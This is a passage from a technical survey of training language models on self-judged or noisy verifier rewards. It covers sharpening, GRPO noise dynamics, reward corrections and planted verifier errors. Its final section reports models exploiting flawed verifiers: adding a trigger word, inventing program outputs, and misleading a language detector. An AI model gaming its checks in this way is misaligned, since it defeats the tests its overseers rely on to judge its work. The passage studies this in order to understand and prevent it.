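When the second stage used true labels, using them in the first stage as well made no difference. After a first stage with true labels, a self-judged second stage added at most 1.4 points and lowered accuracy at two of the four thresholds. This evidence, from one model, suggests that a developer who can label only one batch of puzzles would do better to label the later, harder one.

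Repeating the training on the same easy puzzles gave a similar result. The second self-judged round raised accuracy from 40.7% to 43.3%, and the third raised it to 44.1%. When the second round used true labels instead, accuracy reached 53.2%. The model could still learn a great deal from those puzzles, so its own labels must have caused the plateau. This is surprising if its verdicts had improved as much as the counts suggest. Perhaps the remaining mistakes are ones the model makes consistently as both solver and judge, which a sample of 100 answers to mixed puzzles would hardly reveal.

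### Mathematics and a stricter filter

Gains were smaller when Qi and colleagues trained on a broad collection of mathematics and science questions. The 4B model rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems with tables, and stayed level on GSM8K. Doubling the training data from 20,000 to 40,000 pairs brought little benefit and lowered some scores. Many of the questions have no automatically checkable answer, so there was no run trained on true labels, and the share of its gain that self-judged training would achieve is unknown.

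The researchers suggest that the model can't reliably judge open-ended solutions. That may be true, but in a separate check on 60 questions from each source, the 4B model correctly judged 81% to 89% of MATH answers and only 53% to 60% of puzzle answers, depending on the prompt. It may matter more that the puzzle runs used the same kind of problem for training and testing, whereas the mathematics runs trained on one collection and tested on others.

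Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, obtained much larger gains with a stricter filter. Their models, from the Qwen3 family, wrote eight solutions to each of tens of thousands of unlabelled questions. Each solution then had to pass three checks:

- **Cycle consistency.** The model reads only the solution, guesses which question it answers, and compares that guess with the real question.
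- **Factual errors.** The model looks for false claims, faulty arithmetic and bad logic.
- **Total correctness.** The model works out its own solution for comparison and rejects anything incomplete.

The model ran each of three checks five times, and a solution was discarded if any of the 15 verdicts was negative. If a correct solution passes each run with probability 0.98 and a wrong one with probability 0.8, and the verdicts are independent, 74% of correct solutions pass all 15 runs but only 3.5% of wrong ones do. Verdicts from one model are far from independent, so the filter separates correct from wrong solutions less well than these figures suggest. The researchers kept the first solution to each question that passed and trained the model to reproduce it.

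The 4B model improved on all six test benchmarks. Its score rose from 59.3% to 69.3% on AIME 2026 and from 39.3% to 46.0% on HMMT, another high-school mathematics competition. The abstract gives gains of 16.7 points in mathematics, 11.1 in science and 8.3 in coding, but each figure is the sum of the gains on two benchmarks. The next table gives the averages, including those for a control trained on unfiltered solutions.

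| Subject | Gain with the filter | Gain without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +8.4 | +2.4 |
| Science | +5.6 | +3.3 |
| Coding | +4.2 | −1.6 |

The control matters because training on a model's own unfiltered output can also improve it, perhaps by making its answers more regular. In science, training without any verification produced more than half of the gain. In coding, training lowered performance without the filter and raised it with the filter. A simpler filter, which also required five unanimous judgments but checked only whether the solution was correct, produced a gain of 4.9 points in mathematics.

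The size of the mathematics gain is less certain than its direction. AIME 2026 has 30 problems, so a ten-point gain is three problems. Lee and Liang also varied the number of solutions per question and of verdicts per check, and none of the eight other combinations gained more than 4.7 points on that test. The simpler filter gained 5.4 points. With the full three-check filter, keeping every accepted solution instead of only the first cut the average gain in mathematics from 8.4 to 4.9 points. Lee and Liang also used labelled validation sets to choose which checkpoint to report, so the evaluation relied partly on labels even though the training data did not. They did not run a comparison trained on true labels, so the share of the possible gain that the filter captured is unknown.

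Lee and Liang also used the filter on the untrained 4B model at test time, which took up to 168 model calls per problem. With the filter, the untrained model scored 68.0% on AIME 2026 and 45.3% on HMMT, slightly below the trained model's scores with one call. Training seems to have given the model the benefit of filtering without the extra calls.

### The sharpening interpretation

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this effect sharpening. They start from an apparent paradox. A model that trains only on its own output receives no new information, so it is unclear why it should improve. Their answer builds on the argument that checking is often easier than solving: training on the model's own verdicts makes good but rare responses more frequent. They define a sharpened model as one that, for each question x, approximately returns

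the answer y with the highest r(y | x)

where r is a score that the original model assigns to its own answers, such as their probability or its verdict on them.

In an idealised loop, each round teaches the model to produce answers in the same proportions as the accepted ones. By the earlier formula for precision, each round therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by TPR/FPR. The table follows four invented questions through three rounds, assuming that this ratio stays constant.

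| Initial chance of a correct answer | TPR/FPR | Chance after three rounds | Initial coverage, 32 samples | Coverage after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 87% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 2% | 3 | 36% | 48% | 100% |
| 2% | 1/3 | 0.08% | 48% | 2% |
| 0% | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the first question, accuracy more than quadruples while coverage hardly changes. On the third, the model favors its wrong answers, and a correct solution it used to find occasionally almost disappears. On the last, the model has no correct answers to amplify. Over many questions, sharpening would typically raise pass@1 and leave coverage flat.

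Qi and colleagues found that training on self-judged answers raised pass@1 much more than pass@32. Over three self-judged rounds, the 4B model's pass@1 on the puzzles rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while its pass@32 rose from 78.0% to 78.8%. On MATH-500, pass@1 rose by 2.5 points and pass@32 by 0.2.

Neither test could have shown a very different result. Guessing everyone's type at random would give a pass@32 of about 60% on these puzzles, so much of the 78% may be luck. MATH-500 answers are harder to guess, but the model already solved 93.8% of those problems within 32 attempts, which left little room for improvement. The paper also doesn't give pass@32 for the oracle runs, so we can't tell from these figures whether training on true labels would have helped the model solve more problems within 32 attempts.

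*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) found that sharpening occurs even with an error-free verifier. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote short programs that transform text, and an exact interpreter checked them. After two rounds of training on verified programs, the share of easier tasks solved within eight attempts rose from 46.0% to 53.0%. With 64 attempts, however, the original model solved 68.0% and the trained one 61.5%. The original model also outperformed the trained one at 64 attempts in all four training runs and on a harder set of tasks. Oracle labels and the model's own labels can both only select among answers the model produces, so sharpening doesn't explain why self-judged training falls short of oracle training.

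Evidence against sharpening would have to show a trained model solving problems that the original practically never solves, even when the original gets many more attempts. Higher coverage at 32 samples isn't enough, as the second question in the table shows. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to such evidence. Training on problems chosen near the limit of the model's ability raised pass@256, and the model solved problems it had missed in all 256 attempts before training. Ordinary RLVR slightly lowered pass@256 on average.

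Training can do more than select among a model's own attempts when an outside source supplies the correct answers. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a Qwen3 model wrote small programs and predicted what they would print, and an interpreter supplied the true outputs. The model trained on the true outputs it had predicted wrongly, including those it never got right, and roughly doubled its accuracy on a fresh exam.

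### Apparent gains in an untrained model

Claims about newly solved problems are easy to get wrong, because a model's results vary even when the model doesn't change. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation by repeatedly testing an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B as if it had gone through training.

The model first answered the same 200 MATH-500 problems twice, with settings that should always select the most probable next word. On the second pass it solved six problems it had failed before and failed nine it had solved. A researcher who saw these numbers after a training run might conclude that training had done more harm than good. Most of the changes arose because the server processes many requests together, which slightly alters the calculations. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

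If a single success counts as a new ability, chance can look like improvement even with many samples. In one test with 128 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems, the untrained model never solved 25 of them. In a second test, it solved seven of those 25, each exactly once. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 25% chance of failing every time in the first test and succeeding at least once in the second. After training on its own correct solutions, the model solved 32% of the previously unsolved problems at least once, but the untrained model's results ranged from 0% to 36% across 110 comparisons.

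Xu and colleagues therefore pooled eleven tests of the untrained model, giving 1,408 attempts per problem, and counted an improvement only when it was statistically significant. They then compared three ways of choosing training solutions, using the same questions and about the same number of examples. The first kept the model's own solutions that matched its majority answer, and the second kept those that matched the true answer. The third used solutions from a stronger model, GPT-OSS 120B, that matched the true answer. The last column covers 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

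| Training data | Runs | Change in AIME accuracy, points | Rarely solved problems improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions, majority vote | 3 | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Own solutions, true answers | 1 | +1.8 | 2 |
| Stronger model's solutions, true answers | 3 | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |

The untrained copy did not improve on any problem under this test. True labels gave about the same result as a vote, whereas in the puzzle study they added several points. The training was short and only one run used true labels, so the test could have missed a modest advantage. But new solutions from a stronger model clearly helped more than better labels for the model's own solutions. On the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, even the advantage from the stronger model's solutions was too small to be statistically significant.

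The three majority-vote runs differ by almost five points, although only the random seed changed. Lee and Liang trained once per setting, so the random seed could account for part of the difference between their filters. The 4B model's 9.7-point gain on the puzzles is less likely to be due to chance, but Qi and colleagues averaged over repeated tests of a trained model, not over repeated training runs.

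A gain in average accuracy can also hide losses on individual problems. On 1,163 mathematics problems of medium difficulty, training on solutions that matched the true answer raised Qwen3-8B's mean accuracy by 5.6 points. But its accuracy fell below 41% on 106 problems that it had solved at least half the time before training, while an untrained copy showed the same drop on about eight. The problems were deliberately chosen near the 50% mark, where such losses are easiest to see, so the rate would be lower on an ordinary test.

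## How random verifier errors affect training

If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, acceptance triples the odds that an answer is correct. If the model gets a question right 10% of the time, choosing among accepted answers reaches at most 25% accuracy. Training on those answers can raise accuracy further because the next round of filtering starts from a better model.

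### Repeated filtering

In the idealised loop behind sharpening, each round multiplies the odds again. After n rounds,

odds of a correct answer = p / (1 − p) × (TPR / FPR)^n

With p = 0.1 and a ratio of 3, accuracy rises from 10% to 25%, then 50%, then 75% over three rounds, and would reach 90% in a fourth.

This works only if the model copies the proportions of the accepted answers exactly and the two error rates stay the same as the model changes. The verifier's errors also have to be random, meaning that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct.

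If the errors aren't random, accuracy can stop improving after the first round. Suppose the verifier always gives the same answer the same verdict and accepts 30% of wrong answers. The first round raises accuracy to 25%, as before. But the model now produces only answers that the verifier accepts, so further rounds remove nothing and accuracy stays at 25%. With random errors, accuracy would keep rising because each round would reject about 70% of the remaining wrong answers but only about 10% of the correct ones.

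The limit Dorner and colleagues derived for training, where accuracy ends at the verifier's precision, applies when the verifier's verdicts are fixed. Matching programs are close to that case, since they always judge the same final answer the same way. But a language-model judge may change its verdict with the wording of a solution or from one run to the next.

### Random errors in reinforcement learning

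Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the counterpart for GRPO. Their result depends on Youden's index,

J = TPR − FPR

which is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that prefers wrong answers. The verifier above has a J of 0.6. It gives correct answers an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.3. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only the difference of 0.6 affects training.

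Let w be the share of the model's answers to a question that are wrong, so w = 1 − p. It changes during training at the rate

dw/dt = −η × (J / σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

Here t is training time in steps, η is the learning rate, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. σ equals √(q(1 − q)), where q = TPR − J × w is the share of answers that the verifier accepts. The factor w(1 − w) appears twice because the model learns to prefer correct answers only from groups that contain both correct and incorrect ones, and because an update of a given size changes a probability most when that probability is near one half.

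The sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above zero, w falls until it reaches 0 and every answer is correct.
- If J is zero, the rewards have no consistent direction and accuracy only drifts at random.
- If J is below zero, w rises until every answer is wrong.

When J is above zero, the right-hand side is negative for every w between 0 and 1, so accuracy can't settle below 100%. A noisier verifier makes w fall more slowly but doesn't change its final value, a result Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". This result doesn't apply to a question the model never answers correctly, because w starts at 1 and stays there.

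The equation describes average behaviour over large groups and small training steps. A fuller version, with several kinds of correct and wrong answers, has the same three regimes. It also predicts that the model will concentrate on whichever correct approach was most common at the start, so training makes the correct answers less varied.

Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5. However, the speed also depends on σ, which depends on the model's accuracy. The table gives speeds calculated from the equation, as a percentage of the speed with a perfect verifier.

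| TPR | FPR | J | Speed at p = 0.1 | Speed at p = 0.5 | Speed at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 38 | 61 | 49 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 53 | 42 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 20 | 42 | 53 |

The last two verifiers have the same J, but one makes only false negatives and the other only false positives. False positives slow training more while the model is usually wrong, and false negatives slow it more once the model is usually right. GRPO divides by σ, which magnifies whichever verdict is rare. On a hard question, acceptances are rare, and each one is very informative if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. On an easy question, rejections are rare, and each one is very informative if the verifier never rejects a correct answer.

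### Tests of the equation

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the unit-test verdicts at chosen rates. They repeated every setting five times, and each run lasted 1,410 steps with groups of eight answers. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 separate validation problems.

| J | FPR | False negative rate | Accuracy after training (%) | Change in points |
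|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6 | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0 | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6 | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4 | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −12.6 |

Accuracy rose when J was above zero, hardly moved at zero and fell below it, as the equation predicts. The equation also predicts that the decline slows as accuracy approaches zero, but at J = −0.1 accuracy fell much further than this implies. Rad and colleagues suggest that the model may have started writing answers beyond the length limit, which automatically earned no reward. That would add false negatives and push J lower. The researchers also acknowledge that the runs were too short to show that noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy.

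At J = 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives. This is better explained by the low starting accuracy, 12.8%, than by what happens at the end of training. At that starting accuracy, the equation predicts that training is more than twice as fast with false negatives alone as with false positives alone. With groups of only eight answers, the advantage shrinks to about 25%, because a verifier that rejects 70% of correct answers then leaves most groups with no accepted answer. Rad and colleagues instead link the difference to their result for the end of training, when the share of wrong answers shrinks in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives and to 1/t with them, but that result favours a verifier without false negatives, which did worse here.

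Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite asymmetry in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*. When they trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, false negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives. The two results may be compatible, since GSM8K is fairly easy and, according to the equation, false negatives do more harm than false positives once accuracy passes 50%.

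Their main finding is harder to reconcile with "rate, not fate". Sampling more answers per question brought sharply diminishing returns, and the gap with training on an error-free verifier persisted. Rad and colleagues had expected both larger groups of answers and longer training to help. In their equation, though, t counts training steps, and larger groups mainly reduce random variation around the predicted path. The experiment therefore shows that sampling more answers isn't enough to make up for a noisy verifier, but not whether enough extra training steps would close the gap.

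### How much random noise training tolerates

Other studies seem to disagree about how much a noisy verifier harms training. Flipping verdicts at random caused small losses in performance in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) and *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). Training on wrong labels caused large losses in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026).

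| Study | Task | Errors | Points lost against clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Python | 20% of groups flipped | Less than 1 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Python | 10% of single answers flipped | 2.1 |
| Lv and colleagues | Mathematics | 40% of questions flipped | 3.8 |
| Zhu and Kang | Mathematics | 50% of labels wrong | More than 3 |
| Zhu and Kang | Mathematics | 100% of labels wrong | 9.0 |

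Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. In one version, they flipped all the test results for a group of 16 answers at once. The best score in each run fell by an average of no more than one point at flip rates up to 20%, about two points at 30%, and 8.3 points at 40%. The small losses are uncertain because the validation set has only 90 problems. At a 20% flip rate, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

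Flipping single answers lowered the final score more than flipping whole groups at the same rate. With 10% flips, the final score was 86.3% for single answers and 88.3% for whole groups, compared with 88.4% for clean training. J is 0.8 in both cases, so J alone doesn't determine how much the score drops.

Flipping a whole group's rewards affects training differently from flipping single rewards because of how GRPO normalises rewards. If a flip reverses every reward in a group, every advantage changes sign. With flip rate f, the average advantage is 1 − 2f times the clean one, so it keeps the correct sign as long as f is below one half. If all 16 answers in a group are correct, a group flip leaves the rewards equal, so the group has no effect on training. Flipping one of those 16 rewards gives that correct answer an advantage of about −3.9 and each of the others about +0.26. If each reward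 is flipped independently with 10% probability, 81% of all-correct groups contain at least one flipped reward. These errors don't favour wrong answers on average, but they add a lot of noise to the updates on questions the model has already mastered.

Lv and colleagues argued that flipping the rewards for individual answers adds little effective noise, so they flipped the rewards for every answer to a question. Results from Plesner and colleagues contradict this argument, but they come from only two runs per type of single-answer noise for Qwen3 8B and one run for a second model, GLM4 9B.

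Even at a flip rate of 50%, where J is zero, the best scores averaged 60%, up from 49% before training. Plesner and colleagues never flipped the penalty for failing to put code in the required format, so the model could still learn from it. They also replaced the tests with language-model judges, whose errors aren't random. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge led to a best score of 87.1%, but training with a 4-billion-parameter judge led to only 70.4%, even though both judges accepted over 90% of correct results.

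### Why a model can improve with very noisy rewards

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO, an older method that compares rewards with a second network's prediction instead of a group mean. With rewards flipped on 40% of questions, the model's MATH-500 score rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for clean training. Training failed when rewards were flipped on 50% of questions. Gupta and Joshi point out that the equation predicts this failure, because J is then zero.

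In a further experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First, I need to", without checking its answers. The score still peaked at 70.2%, then fell because the model kept re-examining its reasoning until it ran out of space.

Most of the rise from 5% therefore didn't depend on knowing which answers were right. Clean verdicts added 5.6 points to what the phrases achieved, and verdicts with 40% flipped added 1.8, about a third as much. The proportion is rough because it compares differences between peak scores on 500 questions. Still, it suggests that the flips removed much of the verdicts' contribution, but little of the total gain.

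Models without this hidden ability tolerate less noise. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama 3.1 8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of questions were flipped. J is 0.4 at that noise level, so the equation predicts only slower learning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion across several domains, finding that true rewards always worked best and noisy ones helped mainly on tasks that already suited the model.

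The choice of benchmark can also make it harder to tell how random verifier errors affect training. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model can complete the text of 54.6% of them, so it has probably seen many of them before. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025 and in other model families. Of the 46 training studies in the survey, 44 use a Qwen model.

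### Wrong labels are a different kind of error

In earlier research, models did surprisingly well after training on supposedly wrong labels collected from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own mistakes, but 16.4% of those labels were correct. Zhu and Kang removed the correct ones and trained on the remaining 12,769 problems. The resulting model scored lower than one trained on clean labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another American competition. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. With more than one attempt per problem, it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the original model.

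A wrong label differs from a random flip because it rewards the same wrong answer every time. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives one common wrong answer 50% of the time and gives other wrong answers 20% of the time. If the label is the common wrong answer, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts 5/7 of the wrong ones. J for this question is −0.71, so training pushes the model towards that wrong answer. If only one question in ten has such a label, J over the whole dataset can still be well above zero, and more training then makes the model worse on that question while improving it on the other nine.

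Zhu and Kang's measurements fit this account. The model earned 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on the clean ones, because it already tended to give those answers. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

In a similar experiment with seemingly more favourable results, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced labels with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models improved on new problems even when almost all the labels were wrong, but Llama models earned high rewards in training and generalised poorly. Zhu and Kang's model also scored higher after training than before when given one attempt per problem. A model trained on wrong labels can therefore improve and still perform well below one trained on correct labels.

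People make this kind of error too. Zhu and Kang sampled 600 problems from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them. Five models trained on the original versions scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

### Recovering rejected correct answers

The false negatives of answer matching aren't fully random either. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% of which were correct, and report that rejections cluster by question. If a matcher can't parse the form of a question's answer key, it rejects every correct answer to that question, and the model learns nothing from the question.

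TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier from 2025, rechecks only the answers that a rule-based matcher has rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. In one comparison, accuracy was 54.5% with rechecking and 51.8% without it. Without rechecking, false negatives (correct answers that the matcher rejected) slowed early learning and lowered the final result.

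A second check can also do harm, because it gives every wrong answer another chance to pass. If the second verifier accepts a share c of the correct answers it sees and a share e of the wrong ones, it raises J only if

(1 − TPR) × c > (1 − FPR) × e

The rule-based matcher that Cai and colleagues tested on MATH-500 had a J of 0.896. Adding their lenient language-model judge as a second check on the answers the matcher rejected would lower J to 0.65, if the judge made errors at its usual rates on those answers. A judge that recovered the same share of correct answers would raise J only if it accepted fewer than 8.7% of the wrong ones. TinyV's false positive rate is unreported, though its results suggest that the rate was low enough.

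### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the verifier's error rates, they can adjust the rewards instead of replacing the verifier. Cai and colleagues propose two such corrections. The backward correction replaces the verifier's reward r, which is 0 or 1, with

(r − FPR) / J

For the verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, the correction gives accepted answers a reward of 1.17 and rejected answers −0.5. Correct answers then receive 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 on average, and wrong ones receive 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0, the same as with a perfect verifier. GRPO would undo the correction when it subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the correction has to come after that step.

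The backward correction requires both error rates, and the corrected rewards become erratic as J approaches zero. With a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.4, an accepted answer receives a reward of 6 and a rejected one receives −4. These rewards are still correct on average, but individual rewards are mostly noise. The correction restores the size of the learning signal without adding information about which answers are correct.

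The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It gives each accepted answer a weight equal to that rate, here 0.1, and each rejected answer a weight of −0.9. The average weight is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 for correct answers and 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = −0.6, or −J, for wrong ones. As long as J is positive, training therefore makes wrong answers less likely relative to correct ones, whatever the false positive rate. Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejections. According to Gupta and Joshi, a sample of about 10% is enough.

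In a test where the verifier rejected correct answers because of their format, the forward correction raised the average score from 20.4 to 31.2. With ordinary verifiers, the two corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points. A related method, *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), also estimates how often rewards flip before correcting them. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics, using error rates taken from a set of labelled answers.

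Corrections of this type fail when the errors depend on the question. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rates for a dataset in which half the labels were wrong, and it did no better overall than ordinary GRPO. On BIRD, models trained with it remained 5.1 to 16.3 points behind models trained on the corrected data. A single pair of error rates describes only the average question, so the training program can't use it to identify which questions have a negative J and need their rewards reversed.

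### When a delay becomes a permanent loss

Even if noise only slows training, it can lower the final accuracy, because developers usually fix the number of steps in advance. Suppose a perfect verifier would raise accuracy on a question from 10% to 90% by the end of the planned run. By the equation, training with the verifier that has a J of 0.6 would raise accuracy to only about 48% in the same number of steps, and reaching 90% would take 1.9 times as many.

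Extra steps don't help enough if training also penalises the model for departing from its starting behaviour, as many training programs do to keep it stable. The penalty pulls accuracy back towards its starting value, and the pull grows as the model moves away. Rad and colleagues show that accuracy settles where the two forces balance. In the simplest case this happens when

log(p / (1 − p)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) = (η / β) × (J / σ) × p(1 − p)

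Here p₀ is the starting accuracy and β is the strength of the penalty. The right-hand side contains J, so the final accuracy now depends on the verifier's error rates. With a starting accuracy of 50% and η/β = 8, accuracy would level off at 91% with a perfect verifier and at about 84% with the verifier whose J is 0.6. If J is negative, the penalty helps by stopping accuracy from falling to zero.

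Rad, Plesner, Lv and their colleagues trained without this penalty, which may be one reason they saw so little lasting damage. The experiments in *Noise-corrected GRPO* used the penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips in those experiments lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The runs also left out clipping, a standard limit on how much one update can change the model. Restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the noise and the penalty don't explain the whole loss.

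## Verifier errors that a model learns to exploit

A model cannot exploit random verifier errors, because every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Systematic errors depend on a property of the answer other than its correctness, such as its format or how close it is to the true value. A model can raise its reward by producing more answers with that property, which changes the verifier's error rates. Rates measured before training may therefore poorly predict how often the verifier errs later.

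### A wrong answer that always passes

Suppose that 30% of a model's answers to a question are correct, 5% are one particular wrong answer, A, and 65% are other wrong answers. The verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the other wrong answers, and it always accepts A. Its false positive rate is (0.05 + 0.065)/0.70, or 16%. Its J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, is 0.74. If the verifier accepted every wrong answer with the same 16% probability, repeated filtering would raise accuracy to 93% in two rounds and 99% in three.

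If the verifier always accepts the wrong answer A, each round multiplies the share of correct answers by 0.9, the share of A by 1 and the share of other wrong answers by 0.1, then rescales the three shares to total 100%.

| Rounds | Correct | Answer A | Other wrong answers | J for these answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 70% | 13% | 17% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 81% | 17% | 2% | 0.00 |
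| 3 | 81% | 19% | 0.2% | −0.09 |
| 10 | 68% | 32% | 0% | −0.10 |
| 17 | 50% | 50% | 0% | −0.10 |
| 30 | 20% | 80% | 0% | −0.10 |

Accuracy peaks at about 81% after two or three rounds and then declines, and A becomes more common than the correct answers after about 17 rounds. The first two rounds remove nearly all the wrong answers that the verifier is good at catching. As a result, A's share of the wrong answers rises from 7% at the start to 88% after two rounds, and the false positive rate rises from 16% to 90% even though the verifier hasn't changed.

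Long-run accuracy depends on whether the verifier accepts A more often than it accepts correct answers. If it accepted every correct answer, accuracy would level off at 86%. If it accepted A only 80% of the time, accuracy would eventually approach 100%.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. Like the earlier formula for repeated filtering, it assumes exact copying, fixed acceptance rates, and no other data entering the loop. It also treats one question in isolation, whereas training on other questions could make A more or less common.

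Under similar assumptions, the decline is a general result. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied a model that repeatedly retrains on the outputs people pick from its samples. If people choose among many samples at a time, each round changes the probability of an output x according to

new probability of x ∝ old probability of x × e^(r(x))

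where r(x) is a score for how much people like it. Putting the acceptance rates 0.9, 1 and 0.1 in place of e^(r(x)) gives the example above. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model ends up producing only the outputs with the highest score, provided it produced some of them at the start. Here that means only A. Adding a fixed share of reference data in every round prevents this complete takeover.

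Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, derive a similar result for linear regression, in which a model estimates unknown coefficients from data. Their verifier has its own, slightly wrong estimate and accepts data points that roughly fit it. Over many rounds of retraining on accepted data, the model's estimate moves towards the verifier's. If the true value is 2 and the verifier's estimate is 2.3, a model that starts at 1.5 improves until it reaches 2, then gets worse as it approaches 2.3. Stricter or looser filtering changes how fast the model's estimate moves but not where it ends up. Yi and colleagues report that experiments with a small image generator and a small language model agreed with the theory.

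### Arithmetic with planted errors

For reinforcement learning, the most detailed evidence comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer without error. They added one faulty rule at a time to this verifier, so they could compare the reward the model received with its true accuracy throughout training. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, and at each step the model answered 64 new questions four times each.

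They distinguish three kinds of damage. In a delay, accuracy lags behind the error-free run but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, it rises but stops at a lower level, and in a collapse, it falls. The table gives pass@1 after training, in percent, on 500 new questions.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | Normal training |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
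| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer that names a certain programming language | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2% at the sampling setting used in training. With less random sampling, the untrained Qwen model scored 53.3%, so its two plateaus are smaller improvements than they look. The experiment also doesn't establish that OLMo's learning was only delayed when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. OLMo finished 13.5 points below the error-free run, and more training steps might not have closed that gap.

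The rule that accepted approximate answers stopped the learning early. By about step 50, nearly all wrong answers were close enough to pass, so almost every answer earned the same reward and the model had little to learn from.

The two similar word rules led to very different behaviour. With the polite word, the models put it at the start and still worked through the sum, mostly correctly. With the name of the programming language, they wrote a short program and made up its output because they couldn't run it. In one case, the model reported about −33.05 for the sum above, which equals 79.637. Training also reduced success over repeated attempts, with the share of questions Qwen solved at least once in 16 attempts falling from 86.2% to 4.0%.

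Systematic false negatives did less harm because a model can learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to mislead the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though after a longer delay. A model can avoid false negatives this way only if the verifier accepts some form of correct answer.

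### Which errors take hold

To predict whether an error leads to a plateau or a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t, meaning the property that makes the verifier accept a wrong answer:

C(t) = (1 / |S_t|) × Σ A*(y), summed over the answers y in S_t

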